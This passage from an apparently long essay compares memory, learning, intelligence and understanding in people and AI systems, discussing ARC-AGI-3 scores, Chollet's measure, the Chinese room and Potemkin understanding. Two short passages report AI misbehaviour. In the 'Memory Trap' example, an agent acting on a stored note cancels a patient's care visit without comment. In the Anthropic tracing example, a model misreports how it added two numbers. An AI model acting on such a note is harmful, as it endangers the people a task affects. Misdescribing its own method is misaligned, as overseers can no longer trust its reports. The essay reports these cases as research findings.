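For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, so they denied almost every number. This suggests that they used the context window more to reread text than to hold information that had not been written down. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

A model can also use its context window for tasks that psychologists would assign to episodic memory. For *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models*, Pink, Vo and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 people who had recently finished the novel *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*. The participants read two 50-word passages and said which came earlier in the book. Two Llama models did the same with the whole novel in their context windows. People and models were both near chance for passages close together and improved as the distance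 grew. The models did about as well when the researchers shuffled the book in blocks of four sentences, so the models weren't relying on the plot. Nobody has tested people on a shuffled version, and they may well rely on the plot.

In AI systems, the usual counterpart of episodic memory is a log of past events. In an experiment that Du describes, simulated characters kept entries such as "Isabella saw Klaus painting in the park at 3pm", each with a time and an importance score. Dorri and Zwick call such logs "pseudo-episodic" because no experience goes with them. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, compare brains with language models and define "lived episodic memory" as memory of personally experienced events, which they say language models lack. That may be true, but it's hard to test. *EMemBench* (2026) offers a distinction that is easier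 to test, between looking things up in a fixed record and deciding what to store from one's own experience and when to revise it.

Liang and colleagues match a model's weights to abstract long-term memory, and Dorri and Zwick call them "semantic-like". But Du also finds semantic memory in external stores. For example, an agent whose user has corrected its date format three times may record a general preference for DD/MM/YYYY. Skills are just as hard to assign to either the weights or an external store. Voyager, an agent that plays the game Minecraft, saves working routines as computer programs, but its ability to write those programs comes from the model's weights.

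The surveys disagree because the two sets of categories use different criteria. Psychologists distinguish episodic, semantic and procedural memory largely by what a person remembers. Engineers distinguish weights, context windows and stores by where a system keeps information, and the same fact can be in all three. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the human terms only as a vocabulary for design, and warn against treating a long context window as durable memory. That use is sensible, but it doesn't support a definition that equates each human category with the AI component paired with it.

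### Changing a memory directly

Researchers can alter a stored trace to test whether it causes behaviour. *Molecular Mechanisms of Reconsolidation-Dependent Memory Updating* describes an experiment that Nader and colleagues published in 2000. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with a shock. A day later they played the tone again and injected the amygdala, a brain region important for fear, with a drug that blocks protein production. The next day the rats feared the tone less. The drug had this effect only if the rats had just heard the tone, which suggests that retrieval had made the memory vulnerable.

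Salehjahromi and colleagues compare how researchers intervene on memory in rodents, humans and language models. In rodents, researchers can label the neurons that were active during learning and later switch them on or off. In humans, they mostly have to stimulate much larger circuits, which has improved memory in some experiments and impaired it in others. In a language model, they can edit one association in the weights, briefly alter the network's activity, or rewrite an external record, then repeat the same test. Pink and colleagues, for example, traced models' judgements about the order of passages to a single attention head, one of the many attention calculations that a model runs in parallel.

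Changing one external record can have a large effect. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete some test results without checking first, and the agent saved a note that the user didn't want to be asked for confirmation. Later, someone asked it to cancel a care visit at which a patient was due to receive eye drops. The agent raised the problem in all ten runs without the note, but when the note was present and everything else was identical, it cancelled the visit without comment in all ten.

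Salehjahromi and colleagues conclude that language models are ahead in experimental access, "not in memory itself". They add that nobody can yet delete one memory from any of these systems without affecting related knowledge. Ohrimenko's method comes close for external records, since the models still answered almost every question about the facts they were meant to keep. A cruder method that deleted every message similar to the unwanted fact lowered accuracy on that fact to 9%, but also lowered accuracy on the other facts from 100% to 86%.

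### A functional definition and what it lets in

Du describes an agent's memory with a pair of equations that could apply just as well to a person. In simplified form:

new memory = U(old memory, what just happened)

action = π(current input, what the system reads from memory)

U is the rule for updating memory, and π is the policy, the rule for choosing an action. This suggests a functional definition in which a system remembers an event if the event changed its state, the change lasted, and the system later behaves differently because of it. Nader's rats meet this definition, as do the friend who knows about the allergy and the agent with its note about confirmation. The definition also counts what training leaves in the weights as memory, so it overlaps with learning.

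Whether an AI agent meets the definition can depend on whether we count its tools as part of it. A model with fixed weights retains nothing from a conversation once the software clears its context window, but the same model with an external store may retain information from that conversation for years.

The definition also covers much simpler things. A bacterium swimming towards food compares the concentration of food around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, so a single cell has memory in this sense. So does a sheet of paper, which folds more easily along an old crease. Counting the bacterium seems reasonable, but hardly anyone would say that the paper remembers being folded.

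One way to exclude the creased paper is to require that the system can use what it retains for different purposes. The friend can use his knowledge of the allergy to choose a restaurant, buy a present or talk to a paramedic, whereas the crease only affects how the paper folds. Memory is then a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it in both people and AI agents by how many kinds of later task a past event can inform, and after how long. By that measure, the systems that Li and colleagues tested had much less memory than their answers to direct questions suggested.

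## What "learning" means in a person and in an AI system

The functional definition of memory covers some of what people call learning. The friend who heard about the nut allergy behaves differently because of it, so he has learned something. But people also use "learning" to mean getting better at something, as when a child learns to swim. Psychologists have built a definition on change in behavior, and computer scientists have built one on improvement.

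### Change and improvement

The usual definition in computer science comes from Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997). A program learns from experience E, with respect to tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. In Mitchell's example, T is playing checkers, P is the percentage of games won and E is practice games against itself. The definition sets no conditions on what happens inside the program. It is also so broad that, as Mitchell noted, it covers a database that gets better at answering queries as users enter more data.

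The psychologist Jan De Houwer and colleagues define learning as changes in an organism's behaviour that result from regularities in its environment (*What Is Learning?*, 2013). A regularity can be one event that keeps recurring or two things that occur together. The definition works just as well with "agent" in place of "organism".

The two definitions disagree about changes for the worse. A girl who copies her father's mispronunciation of a word has learned it by De Houwer's definition. By Mitchell's definition, whether she has learned depends on whether the performance measure P is correct pronunciation or sounding like her father, so someone has to choose P first.

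Here is how the two definitions treat a child learning the word "whisk" and four ways in which an AI system can change:

| Case | Mitchell | De Houwer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A child hears "whisk" while seeing one, and later fetches it when asked | Counts | Counts |
| Pretraining on text | Counts: prediction improves | Counts: outputs change because of patterns in the text |
| Training by reward | Counts: scores improve | Counts: outputs change because some attempts earned more |
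| In-context learning | Counts if examples raise accuracy | Counts if the context window is part of the agent |
| Notes in an external store | Counts if the notes help and the store is part of the agent | Counts if the store is part of the agent, even if the notes do harm |

In-context learning is the hardest case. Suppose a user shows a model ten invented product codes with their categories and asks it to classify an eleventh. The weights don't change, and all ten examples are still in the context window when the model answers. If the context window is part of the agent, as the comparison with working memory suggests, the examples have changed the agent. Otherwise, one could say the model is only responding to what is in front of it, like a person reading from a crib sheet.

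### Is in-context learning really learning?

Early experiments gave reasons to doubt that language models learn from the examples in a prompt. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) gave 12 models examples with randomly chosen labels, and accuracy barely fell. The models seemed to use the examples more to identify a familiar task than to learn how to do it. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then reversed the labels, so that a positive film review counted as "negative". Small models largely ignored the reversal, but the largest ones followed the reversed rule, which they could only have got from the examples. Adrian de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) concluded that in-context learning is learning, but that it generalised poorly to unseen tasks.

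Puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), provide stronger evidence. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, has at most seven kinds of action, and is not told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers checked that a million random moves did not beat any level after the first, so a player is unlikely to finish a game by luck.

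A model's weights stay the same while it plays one of these games. Its score depends heavily on how much it can retain from earlier in the game. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, the model scored at most 62.7% when it kept only the notes it chose to write, and up to 99.9% when the software also preserved its reasoning between moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels when it kept its reasoning and the software condensed long histories.

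In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything that had happened so far, and revise it. Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this method and 13.33% without it. When a game went badly, Zeng and colleagues replayed it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score. This helped, but it probably can't account for most of a gap that large.

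The models had to discover how each game worked, and they did much better when they could use what they had discovered. These results show the improvement with experience that Mitchell's definition requires, and they are hard to explain as recognition of a familiar task.

### Learning after training

Chen doubts that "learning" means the same thing for people and machines. He writes that people learn by interacting with their surroundings, whereas most AI agents learn only during training, from processed data.

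If learning means changing the weights, this is still mostly right in late 2026, with some exceptions. In the ARC Prize's 2024 contest, for example, some entries trained further on each new puzzle during the test, and *ARC-AGI-3* credits the technique with a score of 53.5% on the first version of the ARC test. But by the functional standard that Chen himself prefers, an agent that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it is learning from interaction.

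Chen's contrast holds only for how long learning lasts. Someone who plays one of these games on Monday will probably play it better on Friday, but a model will do so only if something from Monday's game was saved. Anyone comparing learning in people and models should therefore state whether they are measuring improvement within one session or across several.

Chen also contrasts supervised learning, which AI systems excel at, with human learning, which mostly happens without fixed answers. This point is weaker because nobody labels the text in pretraining. The next token serves as the answer, much as what happens next does for a person trying to predict it.

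### Intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill

If people and AI agents both learn, perhaps whichever learns more efficiently is more intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in knowledge of the task or by training the program on unlimited examples.

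Chen says Chollet's definition of intelligence assumes unlimited data and computing power. Chollet argues nearly the opposite, since he meant the definition to keep skill gained from unlimited data from counting as intelligence.

In simplified form, each task contributes:

value of the skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Chollet averages this over all the tasks in the chosen range. (The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that a system might go through, so a system that only sometimes succeeds scores lower.)

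He defines the terms using the lengths of computer programs. Let H(S) be the length of the shortest program S that performs a task well enough, and H(S | X) the length of the shortest program that produces S when given X. Then:

- **Priors** are the share of the solution that the system starts with: [H(S) − H(S | starting system)] ÷ H(S). If a solution takes 1,000 bits to write down, and 400 bits are enough given what the system already contains, its priors are 0.6.
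- **Experience** is the relevant, new information that the system receives, added up over every step of training and divided by H(S). If a slow learner fails to absorb something and has to be told again, it counts again.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the solution that remains to be found given both the starting system and the simplest program that handles the training cases perfectly.

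Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the simplest rules that fit is "true if greater than zero". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails because it discarded the positions of the two points, which would have been useful here. A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearest one would have been right.

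Nobody can calculate these quantities in general, because no procedure always finds the shortest program. The formula is more useful for showing what a fair comparison has to control for.

Chen also objects that the definition seems to imply that intelligence falls with age, because many studies find that children learn better than adults. That is less odd than it sounds, because psychologists already distinguish knowledge, which grows through much of adulthood, from the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which tends to peak early. His other objection is that learners can progress at different rates at different stages. One student might quickly reach 90% of a skill and then slow down, while another starts slowly and overtakes her. Chollet addresses this by fixing a level of skill before comparing learners, but the ranking can then depend on that level.

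*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. This seems fair, since most people would call someone who proves a great theorem intelligent without asking how much she had read first.

### When the counting starts

A person brings the evolution of the species and their own life history to a new task, while a model brings its pretraining. Chollet's formula adds priors and experience together but measures them differently. Priors include only what the system retained and can never exceed 1, while experience includes everything relevant that the system was offered before it learned the task and has no upper limit. A long history from which the system retained little therefore lowers its score far less when counted as priors than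 when counted as experience.

Suppose a person and a model reach the same skill at a new game, with the same generalisation difficulty. The more intelligent one is then whichever has the lower total of priors and experience. The numbers here are invented:

| Where counting starts | Person | Model | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first move of the game | 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | Model |
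| The person's birth; the model's random starting weights | 0.2 + 5.6 = 5.8 | 0 + 50.4 = 50.4 | Person |
| The beginning of evolution; the model's random starting weights | 0 + 1,005.6 = 1,005.6 | 0 + 50.4 = 50.4 | Model |

In the first row, everything before the game counts as a prior. The model starts out knowing slightly more and learns the rest with less repetition. The second row counts the person's life and the model's pretraining as experience. These offered 5 and 50 units of relevant information, respectively, most of which each player had failed to absorb earlier. The last row also counts evolution as experience, which adds 1,000 units. The ranking of the two players reverses twice across the rows, although their skill stays the same.

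Real figures for language suggest why the second row favours people. The organisers of BabyLM, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child encounters fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. At about three-quarters of a word per token, that is over 100,000 times as many words. The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage, because children also see, touch and do things while they listen. A 13-year-old also knows much less than Llama 3 about law or chemistry, so their skills aren't equal except perhaps in ordinary conversation.

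Evolution is harder to count. If we treat it as a prior, it must be fairly small, because the human genome has about three billion letters of at most two bits each, which could hold at most around 750 megabytes. Chollet similarly calls evolution an extremely low-bandwidth way of moving information from the environment into genes. If we treat it as experience, it would include every ancestor's life and every failed variant. But anyone who adds that to the person's experience should arguably add it to the model's too, since evolved people wrote the text the model learned from.

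Chollet treats most of what people are born with as a prior. He recommends tests that rely only on innate knowledge of objects, goal-directed agents, small numbers and basic geometry. But he exempts innate strategies for learning, which he says are intelligence and so shouldn't be controlled for. By the same reasoning, if pretraining gives a model the ability to learn from its context, that ability should be exempt, and only the model's knowledge of the world should count as a prior. Separating the ability to learn from knowledge would be difficult in both people and models, and Chollet admits that the boundary is partly subjective, because knowledge helps people learn.

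Under his rules for a fair test, the systems should be able to learn the same tasks to the same level and should have similar prior knowledge. A system with more extensive prior knowledge than people have shouldn't take the test. Taken literally, that excludes any model trained on much of the internet.

### People and models on the ARC tests

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is meant to make such knowledge useless. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none involves language.

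Very different mixtures of priors and experience can produce some skill at these puzzles. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small network trained from scratch on only the puzzles, with the test answers hidden. The network solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program with no neural network that searches for rules using hand-built knowledge about objects and patterns. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The higher score on ARC-AGI-2 doesn't make this program more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because Case and Danger supplied more of the solution in advance.

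Models could eventually raise their scores on both versions through practice. Developers can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. *ARC-AGI-3* reports a sign that one model had trained on ARC data. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches ARC's colour code, although nobody had told it the code or mentioned ARC.

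The foundation designed the third version's games partly in response. The games it uses for scoring are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. The score depends on how many actions a player takes, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%, for that level.

To set the baseline, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level the first time they saw it. So the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that people can do so as a group, though an individual could fail many of them. The baseline for each level is roughly the median among those who completed it. Leaving out the people who got stuck makes the target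 harder for a model to reach.

Models improved very quickly on the private games during 2026:

| Model | Reported in | Official setup | Reasoning preserved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – | Zeng and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led the official setup in December with 81.2%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in that setup and 100% with its reasoning preserved. In the same month, the winning score in the contest on the second version's puzzles was 91.25%, up from about 24% a year earlier.

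The scores with reasoning preserved seem more relevant for a comparison with people, because human players can remember their reasoning from one move to the next. On those scores, the best models now match the human baseline, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates efficiency in actions with efficiency in learning. That holds only if counting starts at the first move, as in the first row of the invented comparison. The score doesn't count pretraining or reasoning between moves, however long. Cost is a rough guide to the amount of reasoning left out. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or some $340 a game. The human testers earned $115 to $140 a session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and tried about nine games, which comes to about $21 a game at most. Chollet allows efficiency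 to be measured in computation, time or energy, and people might still beat AI systems on some of those measures.

### Adaptation

Wang connects learning to intelligence by defining a system as intelligent to the extent that it can adapt to its environment when it has too little knowledge and too few resources to solve its problems perfectly. Such a system has limited processing power, has to respond in time, and must accept tasks that nobody prepared it for. A program that follows a known procedure to a guaranteed answer isn't intelligent in this sense, however hard the problem. Chen cites a survey by Monett and Lewis in which 56% of the experts agreed with Wang's definition, more than agreed with any of the other eight definitions in the survey.

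Chen objects that "adaptation" means different things for living things and AI agents. For a living thing, it means gaining an advantage in survival or reproduction. An AI agent has no such interest, so adapting can only mean extending its performance at a set task. He proposes using the second meaning for both. If a person and an AI system learn to recognise faces in Japan, and both can then recognise faces in Kenya, both have adapted in this sense.

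Wang uses "adaptation" to mean that a single system uses past experience to deal with new situations within its lifetime. Survival is a poor account of adaptation in this sense, even for people. Someone who learns to cook for a friend with a nut allergy is adapting, although it does nothing for her own survival. Wang's definition also answers some of Chen's examples of creatures that adapt well but have little intelligence. Tardigrades can endure freezing and high pressure, but they inherited that toughness, and Wang excludes adaptation by evolution. Chen's bacteria can adjust within a lifetime, but they aren't open to new kinds of task.

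A face-recognition test still captures only part of what Wang means by adaptation, because someone else sets the task and decides what counts as success. Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation even if it fails. Suppose a commuter changes her route after a week of traffic jams, and the new road then closes. Her journey gets worse, so by Mitchell's definition she hasn't learned to commute faster. By Wang's definition she has adapted, because the change made sense given her experience. This is a reasonable description of intelligence, but it is difficult to measure because examiners would have to judge whether each change a person or model made was sensible at the time, instead of counting successes.

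Wang contrasts intelligence with "having a constant and invariant ability". A model with fixed weights seems to have such an ability if we consider one response at a time, since the same context always produces the same next-token probabilities. Over a whole game, however, its behaviour changes with what it has found out, so the agent adapts even though the network doesn't. ARC-AGI-3 tests this adaptation under insufficient knowledge, but hardly under insufficient time, because the game waits for each move. A version that kept running while the player was thinking would test more of Wang's definition, since a model would lose game time by reasoning at length between moves.

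## What "understanding" means in a person and in an AI system

The dictionary definition of intelligence that Chen criticises is "the ability to understand and learn well". These are different abilities, since a student can learn to do better on physics exams without understanding physics. People disagree about whether AI systems understand anything, partly because they mean different things by "understand".

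### Four accounts of understanding

A woman who understands why the Earth has seasons can explain that they result from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and can use that explanation to work out that a planet with no tilt would have hardly any seasons. On one account, understanding is this ability to explain and use an idea. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* (Thomas, 2025) gives a demanding version, in which understanding is the ability to generate explanations by working out what would follow if one mechanism changed and the others stayed the same.

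On another account, understanding depends on what produces a person's answers. Someone who understands the seasons has something like a tilted globe circling the sun in her head, which someone who had memorised the same answers would lack. Other people emphasise the link between words and the world, and would say she understands "summer" because her use of the word is connected to actual summers. Some people use "understanding" to mean the experience of grasping something, as when an explanation suddenly makes sense.

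| Understanding as | Evidence in a person | Evidence in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to use and explain | She answers new questions about seasons | It does too, over a wider range of questions, because its mistakes may be unlike a person's |
| A suitable internal model | She draws a correct diagram, and her answers to odd questions fit together | Researchers find the relevant facts represented in the network, and altering them changes its answers in the right way |
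| A link between words and the world | She points to the sun and notices the days getting longer | It picks out the sun in a photograph, or what it writes depends on readings from a thermometer |
| An experience of grasping | She reports it, and others know the feeling from their own case | Unclear, since a model trained on human writing might report the feeling whether or not it had one |

The experience of understanding is unreliable evidence of the ability, even in people. In a 2002 study, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked.

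### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) makes the best-known argument that running a program can't be enough for understanding. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the rulebook tells him which characters to pass back, based only on the shapes of the ones he receives. His answers are as good as a native speaker's. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, but he still doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that a computer doesn't understand Chinese just by running one.

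According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of what produces the answers. A brain can understand English although none of its neurons does, and in the same way Searle, the rulebook and his notes might together understand Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rulebook and did every step in his head, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then hold two systems, and that we couldn't find out whether the other one understands Chinese by asking the one that speaks English.

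The systems reply seems strong enough to block Searle's conclusion, though it doesn't show that the larger system understands. Our intuitions about the room are also a poor guide at the scale of current AI. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications for each token. At one operation a second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token.

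Searle stipulates that the Chinese room's answers are perfect, so no test of its answers could detect what he says is missing. On the ability account, the room understands Chinese. If his argument works, it is about a kind of understanding that may be real but that nobody could use to compare a person's answers with a machine's.

### Form, meaning and grounding

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on form has no way to learn meaning. They define *form* as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and *meaning* as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.

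In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts the cable and impersonates one of the islanders. It does well at small talk. Then the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and it can't help.

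Current language models would give her sensible advice, which suggests that training on text can teach more than the example implies. The octopus had read only two people's chat, whereas models have read many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons. Bender and Koller could answer that giving good advice doesn't show that a system understands meaning. But then the bear example would no longer test for understanding, and the disagreement would be about what meaning is.

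In reply, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that much of a word's meaning is its *conceptual role* (its relations to other concepts), and that a model can learn these relations from text. People blind from birth, for example, use colour words competently. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argued that a word can refer to something because of its history in a community of speakers. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when they say "elm", so perhaps a model that learned the word from our writing does too.

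Bender and Koller's argument also applies only to models trained on form alone. Developers now train many models on images too, and reward them for writing code that runs. Bender still sees the same difference between people and machines. In *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, Downes (2026) comments on interviews with five experts and cites Bender's view that people attach meaning to words. He objects that the experts can't say how people do this.

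*Grounding* is the usual name for what connects symbols to the things they refer to. Ma and Narayanan argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) that grounding doesn't require a body. They define intelligence as having motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They say prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict text well from statistics alone, but the other three need it because an agent has to tell good states from bad ones and find out what its actions change. They argue that an agent can do both in any environment with consistent rules, including a digital one. Their example is an agent that has to earn money online, with a human helper who only follows its instructions.

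Ma and Narayanan concede that their conclusion depends on their definitions. They also think interaction solves the Chinese room problem, but Searle had already considered a version with a robot. He said that if some of the symbols came from a camera and others moved the robot's arms, the man inside would just have more squiggles to process. Ma and Narayanan need the systems reply as well.

This argument works better for some words than for others. An agent that deletes a file and then gets an error when it tries to open it has a direct link to what "file" refers to, but it has no such link to the smell of cinnamon. People also lack direct links for some words, since most of us know "quark" only from what others have said. Researchers could therefore compare grounding in a person and an agent word by word, by checking whether their use of a word changes when the thing it refers to changes.

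### Potemkin understanding

Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) found that models often fail to apply concepts they can define. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, but when asked to write in one, it produced words that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that they didn't. The name comes from Potemkin villages, fake settlements that consisted only of façades.

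They argue that short exams work for people because people tend to make the same few mistakes. For example, many people think that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun, and asking them why Australia has winter in July exposes the mistake. Let an *interpretation* of a concept be a function f that marks every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let f\* be the correct one. People have only a limited set of interpretations, F_h. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions that separates f\* from every other interpretation in F_h.

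Suppose a concept is tested with 20 yes-or-no questions, which have 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of answers. If people's misunderstandings produce only four wrong patterns, an examiner needs at most four questions, one to rule out each pattern. These are the keystone questions. If a model could produce any pattern, the examiner would have to ask all 20. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every keystone question correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, differs from the correct one, f\*.

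Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, using definitions as the keystone. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. The researchers then asked the models to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 (1 = guessing) | About 27% |
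| Produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

When models had to classify several examples correctly as well as give the definition, their later answers were only modestly better. In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate query. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time.

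*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong post, points out that the study has no human comparison. Students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and without a human score nobody knows how much rarer this is in students than in the models. The post also argues that doubling the error rates inflates them, but this applies only to the first of the three tasks. The examples for psychological biases were 40 Reddit responses labelled by hired behavioural scientists, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable disagreements with the labels.

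The definition of potemkin understanding is also strict. Any wrong answer means f ≠ f\*, so a poet who miscounts one line has misunderstood haikus. Psychologists would normally call that a slip. The models err too often for their errors to be occasional slips, but the formal definition doesn't distinguish slips from misunderstanding.

All seven models in the study date from 2024 or early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it on late-2026 models. The results for OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, were mixed. It contradicted itself only about 1.5% of the time. But in another test, models wrote and answered new questions related to an exam question they had got right, then graded the answers, and o3-mini's grades were wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The 2025 failure rates are a poor guide to current models, because recent ARC-AGI-3 scores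 show that newer agents can apply rules they have worked out, at least in games.

### Looking for understanding inside a model

Researchers can also examine what produces a model's answers. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. They could read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to change a piece's colour, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board. The network was therefore using something like a board, as the internal-model account requires.

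Knowing how a network works out its answers could justify confidence in answers nobody has tested. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained another small network to do clock arithmetic with 113 hours instead of 12. It first memorised the examples it had seen, and only much later in training did it get the others right. They found that it had learned to turn each number into an angle and add the angles. Anyone who knows this method can test some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and be fairly confident about the rest, just as a teacher who knows the usual mistakes can be confident about how a pupil will do on new problems.

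Internal evidence can also count against understanding. Keyon Vafa, who co-wrote the Potemkin study, and other colleagues studied a model trained on directions for New York taxi rides. The model nearly always gave valid routes, but the map implied by its answers included streets that don't exist, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers forced it to take detours.

A model may not accurately describe how it reached an answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the size of the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the one, as children learn to do at school. This is a correct way to add, but it wasn't the method the model had used. The example shows that explaining a method and using it can depend on separate mechanisms. It doesn't show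 that the model fails to understand addition, since people also misreport how they reached an answer.

Nobody has a complete account of the mechanisms in a leading model, so for now examiners have to rely mostly on broader testing. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen questions correctly, they can be 95% confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below 1%. The test doesn't measure its error rate on other kinds of question, which is where a keystone was so useful.

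Examiners can choose those other questions by studying how a particular system fails. Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and wants researchers to adapt the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One of her cautionary examples is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was responding to unconscious movements by the people watching him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst discovered this by having people ask questions whose answers they didn't know, a test that no list of schoolchildren's arithmetic mistakes would have suggested.

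### Papers their authors may not understand

AI has weakened a similar inference about people. Until recently, someone who wrote a correct proof of a hard theorem almost certainly understood it. *Explaining the New Policies*, from the organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theoretical computer science conference, says this inference is no longer safe. AI makes it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. The organisers worry about speakers who can't answer basic questions about their own work.

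For its 2027 conference, STOC requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author explains the paper. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the talk should cover the main ideas, the difficulties and how the authors overcame them. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but one of them must appear on screen and give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may be an author on more than five. Despite these requirements, *STOC 2027 Submissions* lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years.

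A person who can explain in a half-hour video why a proof works probably understands it, but they could also be rehearsing a script that AI wrote. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects that reviewers would easily notice a script (*The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, Computational Complexity, 2026). He worries more that judging videos will hurt people who aren't native speakers of English. If it does, the test would partly measure something other than understanding. Live questions are harder to rehearse for. Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) quotes a statement by theory faculty that recommends testing job candidates' understanding of their recent papers, for example with a talk at the blackboard.

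A fluent talk would be much weaker evidence of understanding if a model gave it, because the models in the Potemkin study were already good at explaining things fluently. AI's recent proofs have nearly the opposite weakness, which is that they are hard to follow. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by AI, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *Shtetl-Optimized* the next day that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards proving the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help, partly because it used earlier work without an explanation of why known impossibility results didn't apply.

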